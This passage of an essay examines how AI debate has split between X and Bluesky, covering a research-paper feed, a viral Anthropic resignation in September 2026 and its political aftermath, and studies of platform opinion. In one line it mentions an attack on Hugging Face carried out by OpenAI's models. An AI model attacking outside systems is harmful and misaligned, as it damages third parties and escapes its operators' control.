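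This explanation rests on observers' impressions, because nobody has counted company researchers on either network. It also leaves open why company researchers didn't move. The software developer Manton Reece blames hostility, saying that AI researchers won't move to open platforms "where they would just be criticized". He exaggerates when he says that all of them are still on X, but he is probably right that hostility has helped keep them there since late 2024. Before that, they had reason to stay simply because their colleagues and readers were already there.

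### Why some AI researchers stayed

Some AI researchers still find Bluesky useful, mainly for keeping up with new papers. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a custom feed they built at Cornell Tech and launched in March 2025. The feed shows posts about research from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three keywords typical of paper announcements.

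The feed averaged 889 users a day in April 2025 and 1,147 in August, even though Bluesky as a whole was losing users that year. The feed was new, so some growth was likely, and it serves all fields, not just AI. About half of the people who tried it more than a few times stopped using it after the first week, but most of the others were still using it almost as often four months later.

Several AI researchers praised the feed. Surya Ganguli said it might be the most useful thing he had come across on social media. Naomi Saphra said it made Bluesky useful again for following research, after politics had taken over her home feed. Eugene Vinitsky thought it was the first feed that felt like proper academic Twitter. Greenwood and Garg chose these quotations, so the quotations don't show how common such views are.

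Paper Skygest relies on the same open data stream that van Strien used. Greenwood and Garg show new users a notice about their research and let them opt out of data collection without losing the feed. Developers like the openness too. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, had built a Bluesky tool with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and found the network fun to work with because a simple web page can read its data without logging in. *The Engagement Is Better on Bluesky*, a post on his blog, also mentions that Bluesky doesn't penalise people for sharing links, which helps anyone trying to get a paper read.

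## What stayed on X, and how has the split changed debate about AI?

AI companies still announce their models on X, and researchers still share papers and argue there. In September 2026, one resignation post on X started a week of news about whether AI could kill everyone. Few people on Bluesky speak well of AI, while X has both enthusiasts and critics. This difference probably has more to do with who uses each network than with how the networks work, but the available studies aren't enough to confirm that.

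### What happens on X

People in AI also post demos, job moves and senior departures on X, according to Fischer and Mills. X has invested heavily in live video, and several technology shows now broadcast there. Their audiences are often small by television standards but include many AI insiders. OpenAI bought one of these shows, TBPN, for a rumoured price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

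Some prominent technology executives have recently joined X or started posting there again. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account in July 2026 with a post supporting open AI models, and Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, has one too. Mark Zuckerberg began posting on X again this year, although his own company runs Threads. Researchers at Chinese AI companies use X to reach readers abroad, which Fischer and Mills think helped make open models popular.

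In *Watching X*, Reece (2026) adds two technology writers who came back, Federico Viticci and John Voorhees, and concludes that the AI community on X is growing. He may be right, but a list of well-known names doesn't measure the community's size. People interested in AI are still a tiny part of X's audience.

### How one post became a week of news

On 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. In his view, they were racing to build AI that could improve itself until it far exceeded human ability, and "gambling with our lives".

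Two colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this support was new.

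The story then spread well beyond X:

- On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up the company.
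- On 10 September, news broke that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Newton (2026) describes in *The AI safety vibe shift*.
- On 13 September, Coxon appeared on a national Sunday politics programme (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, while publishing a plan to keep building.
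- On 14 September, Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, reported that the heads of AI companies seemed ready to slow down.
- On 15 September, TIME made the resignation the starting point for a long article on the industry's alarm (Perrigo, *The AI Tipping Point*, 2026). President Trump, meanwhile, was resisting a slowdown and criticising Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*.

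*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 172 million views by 17 September. One person can view a post several times, so fewer than 172 million people saw it. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) was therefore probably wrong to say the posts had reached over 100 million people overnight.

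X alone can't explain the response. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), thinks the difference was the public mood. People had been trying to raise the alarm for years, he argues, but the public wasn't receptive until the Hugging Face attack and a run of AI breakthroughs in 2026. Employees had also been speaking up before Coxon did. In July, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development.

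Some of that week's political news would probably have happened without Coxon. Hawley's investigation concerned the attack, not the resignation. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators together behind an AI safety bill, but senators rarely agree on a new bill within four days, so work on it probably began before the post.

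X's main contribution was probably to put Coxon, his former colleagues and reporters in the same conversation. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022, when few people outside the field were listening. This time he could reply while the field was reading Coxon's thread, and his reply drew 41 million views. SiliconANGLE counted hundreds of industry observers who responded, some alarmed and others doubtful. The investor Azeem Azhar argued on X that if Anthropic believed in the risk, it should list that risk in its IPO documents.

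But the story soon spread beyond X. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #81* that public attention rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Newton, who covers AI for a living, admits that the post made little impression on him at first because he had heard it all before. Its content was new mainly to people outside the AI community.

### A competitor owns the site

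Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025. Because xAI makes Grok, a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic now do much of their public arguing on a competitor's platform.

This matters for two reasons, the first of which is data. When the deal was announced, xAI said it would combine the two companies' data, models, computing power and distribution. Grok can now read the timeline of any user who connects an X account. Some scientists had already objected to X using their posts for AI. The Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack told The Transmitter that he had deleted all 9,000 of his posts because of X's 2024 terms on AI training.

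The second is control over what people see. X decides how to rank posts, and its owner has a commercial interest in which AI news spreads. It is unclear whether X has favoured news about Grok or buried news about its rivals. Coxon's post is a poor test because he was criticising two of xAI's competitors. A post by a researcher who resigned from xAI with the same warning would be a better test.

### Should people who dislike X post there?

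Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, stopped posting on X about three years ago. He announced his return in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026), published on 6 October. In the same article, he listed his reasons for leaving, which included Musk inciting harassment of former employees and posting support for antisemitic conspiracy theories.

Newton still thinks that anyone who can avoid posting on X should, and he did not claim that it had improved. Reece quotes his argument that people who work on AI products and policy refuse to leave X "no matter how bad it gets". He expects the next year to be decisive for AI policy, and felt that trying to influence policy from outside X was like fighting with his hands tied. He had tried the alternatives, and promised to follow the AI community if it ever moved.

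The journalist Karl Bode, in *Casey Newton And John Gruber Slink Back* (2026), calls this a rationalisation. He denies that a reporter has to be on X to write well about AI, and suspects Newton wants attention and a friendlier audience. He says Bluesky often sends more readers to news stories than X does, and that journalists who refuse to post on X show they have clear ethics.

Bode is right that anyone can report on what people write on X without posting there themselves. Newton was still boycotting X when his column on Coxon appeared two days after the resignation, and it quoted the posts and their view counts. But Newton was also talking about influence, which Bode's objection doesn't really address. Someone who wants Anthropic's staff to read a counter-argument this week has a better chance on X, where many of them are already arguing, though it is unclear how much a journalist's posts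 would change their minds.

An awkward consequence of Newton's position is that each prominent person who returns to X for its AI community gives the next person another reason to return. In *X's reverse eternal September* (Newton, 2026), published a week after his announcement, he described X as feeling less like a global town square and more like a clubhouse. That makes it useful for reaching AI insiders but less useful for reaching the public.

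In a Bluesky post in November 2024, Surya Ganguli made a case for X, arguing that scientists should defend research funding to the people questioning it there, "not to the choir in our beautiful blue bubble". Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, worried that scientists moving to Bluesky were retreating to an ivory tower.

Ganguli's argument works only if the people who disagree see the posts and are open to persuasion. The psychologist Nicole Rust thought that scientists who wanted to affect policy had to be on X, because policymakers and the public were there. But she didn't think any scientist had a duty to be there, particularly if it harmed their mental health. She and some others planned to post the same things on X and Bluesky.

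AI safety researchers have given similar advice, though only in a few scattered comments. In 2024, someone on a forum popular with them asked where to post to influence policymakers, voters and experts on a complicated subject. One person replied that the more powerful people were still on Twitter, although they would not use it themselves. This person thought anyone who wanted a sense of public opinion needed both networks, since the two now had different politics. Another suggested posting everything on several networks and continuing with whichever worked.

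Safety researchers combine X with newsletters. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made their case on X. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which publishes its newsletter on Substack and as a podcast. Newton says people now argue about AI policy on Substack as well as X. A newsletter gives its author room to explain and doesn't depend on X's ranking, but it mostly reaches existing subscribers.

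### Has opinion about AI sorted by platform?

If critics of AI moved to Bluesky and enthusiasts stayed on X, the two sides might now rarely meet. There is decent evidence that critics moved to Bluesky. The analysts who mapped the AI community from about 50 Twitter accounts also compared how the American left and right talk about AI. They downloaded roughly 500,000 posts containing AI keywords from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. They then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, extract claims from 10,000 posts per network and rate how negative each claim was.

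At least 64% of the Bluesky claims were negative. The write-up called these claims "very negative", but a reader pointed out that its chart labelled them only somewhat negative, with another 15% very negative, so the exact split is uncertain. One analyst read through the Bluesky posts by hand and struggled to find any that clearly described AI as a force for good. The results are rough because GPT-5 did both the summarising and the rating, and it sometimes took a joke as evidence for the opposite of what its author meant.

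The analysts did not put X through the same test. For X, they collected about 400,000 tweets from some 740 accounts that were influential in AI, and had an AI model summarise each person's views. The accounts fell into five groups:

- people who think advanced AI is dangerous but that good institutions and engineering can make it safe
- people who think superintelligence would kill everyone by default and want a moratorium
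- people who want to build more capable AI as fast as possible
- people who want AI models to be open to all
- sceptics who doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI and care more about present harms

So the AI community on X includes people who want to stop AI development altogether. But the X sample was AI specialists, while the Bluesky sample was ordinary users who mentioned AI, so the difference between them could come from expertise as much as from the network.

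In *Differences in disciplinary concentration and linguistic complexity*, Religa, Mickael and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to Bluesky and X. They collected English-language posts containing the word "science" from the same period, 8,697 from Bluesky and 348,900 from X. They then used software to assign the posts to fields by keyword and measure how they were written.

The differences between posts on the two platforms were small. Bluesky posts were slightly longer, at 30.6 words compared with 28.7, and their reading level was about one school grade higher. On the readability measure with the largest gap, a random Bluesky post would score as harder to read than a random X post about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The software classed 16.6% of Bluesky posts as academic in style, compared with 12.7% on X. Posts on X addressed the reader more often and were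 more likely to mention several fields. AI and computer science made up 13.5% of the mentions of a field on Bluesky and 12.6% on X, too close to count as a difference.

Religa and colleagues suggest that people on Bluesky write more for their peers and people on X more for a general audience. This is plausible, but they did not measure who read the posts. Their search for "science" also misses most specialist discussion, since a researcher announcing a paper on language models has little reason to use the word. They did not measure what people thought of AI either, so the study cannot show whether people with different opinions have ended up on different platforms. It does suggest that Bluesky users still talk about AI.

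The two networks seem to have divided unevenly over AI. Enthusiasm for it is scarce on Bluesky, but criticism is common on both, and the most widely read attack on AI companies in 2026 appeared on X. The type of criticism may differ more than the amount. Coxon feared that AI would become too powerful, while many critics on Bluesky think companies exaggerate what it can do.

### The dispute over the left and AI

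This difference became part of a political argument in February 2026, when Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accused left-wing intellectuals of dismissing AI as glorified autocomplete and partly blamed social media. It argued that someone who turned from a left-wing magazine to Bluesky would find the same view there. Its best example was Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor who writes about using AI. In May 2025, he said he would post less on Bluesky because talking about AI there was "really fraught". A left-wing journalist replied that perhaps people could chase him off the earth too.

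But according to the article, the same dismissal also appears on Reddit and among leftists still on X. If so, Bluesky didn't create the view, though the platform may make it harder to challenge.

Two replies disputed the picture of the left. Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* describes left-wing commentators on Bluesky spending that week debating whether the left hates technology. Its author, Gita Jackson, thinks the real divide is between businesses that impose AI and workers who have to live with it, not between left and right. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* draws on opinion polls and local campaigns against data centres instead of social media. That is a useful corrective, because a few hundred loud accounts on any network can give a misleading idea of what millions of people think.

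### The platform or the people?

Much of the difference between the networks probably existed before anyone moved. Quelle and colleagues found that academics in the arts and humanities joined Bluesky at about twice the rate of those in engineering and computing. A historian who commented under Transformer's article wrote that humanities scholars were mainly upset about what AI had done to teaching, particularly to the college essay. These scholars would have been critical of AI on any network.

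Researchers' opinions of AI also differ by where they work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, told Transformer that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately gone into industry, partly because companies have the computing power they need. Academics were more willing to try Bluesky and company researchers mostly stayed on X, so opinions of AI would have differed between the networks even if using them had changed nobody's mind.

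The platforms themselves seem to have some effect on the debate. Ridicule and blocklists gave AI users on Bluesky a reason to post less or leave, which made the remaining discussion more negative. On X, the ranking algorithm may push discussion in other directions. Bode cites a study that found two months of new Twitter use moved people's politics to the right, but his summary does not cover their views on AI.

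One way to separate the two explanations is to compare what researchers who use both networks write about AI on each, and how their posts change after they join the second. If many are enthusiastic about AI on X but keep quiet about it on Bluesky, as Mollick decided to do, the difference can't be due only to who chose which network.
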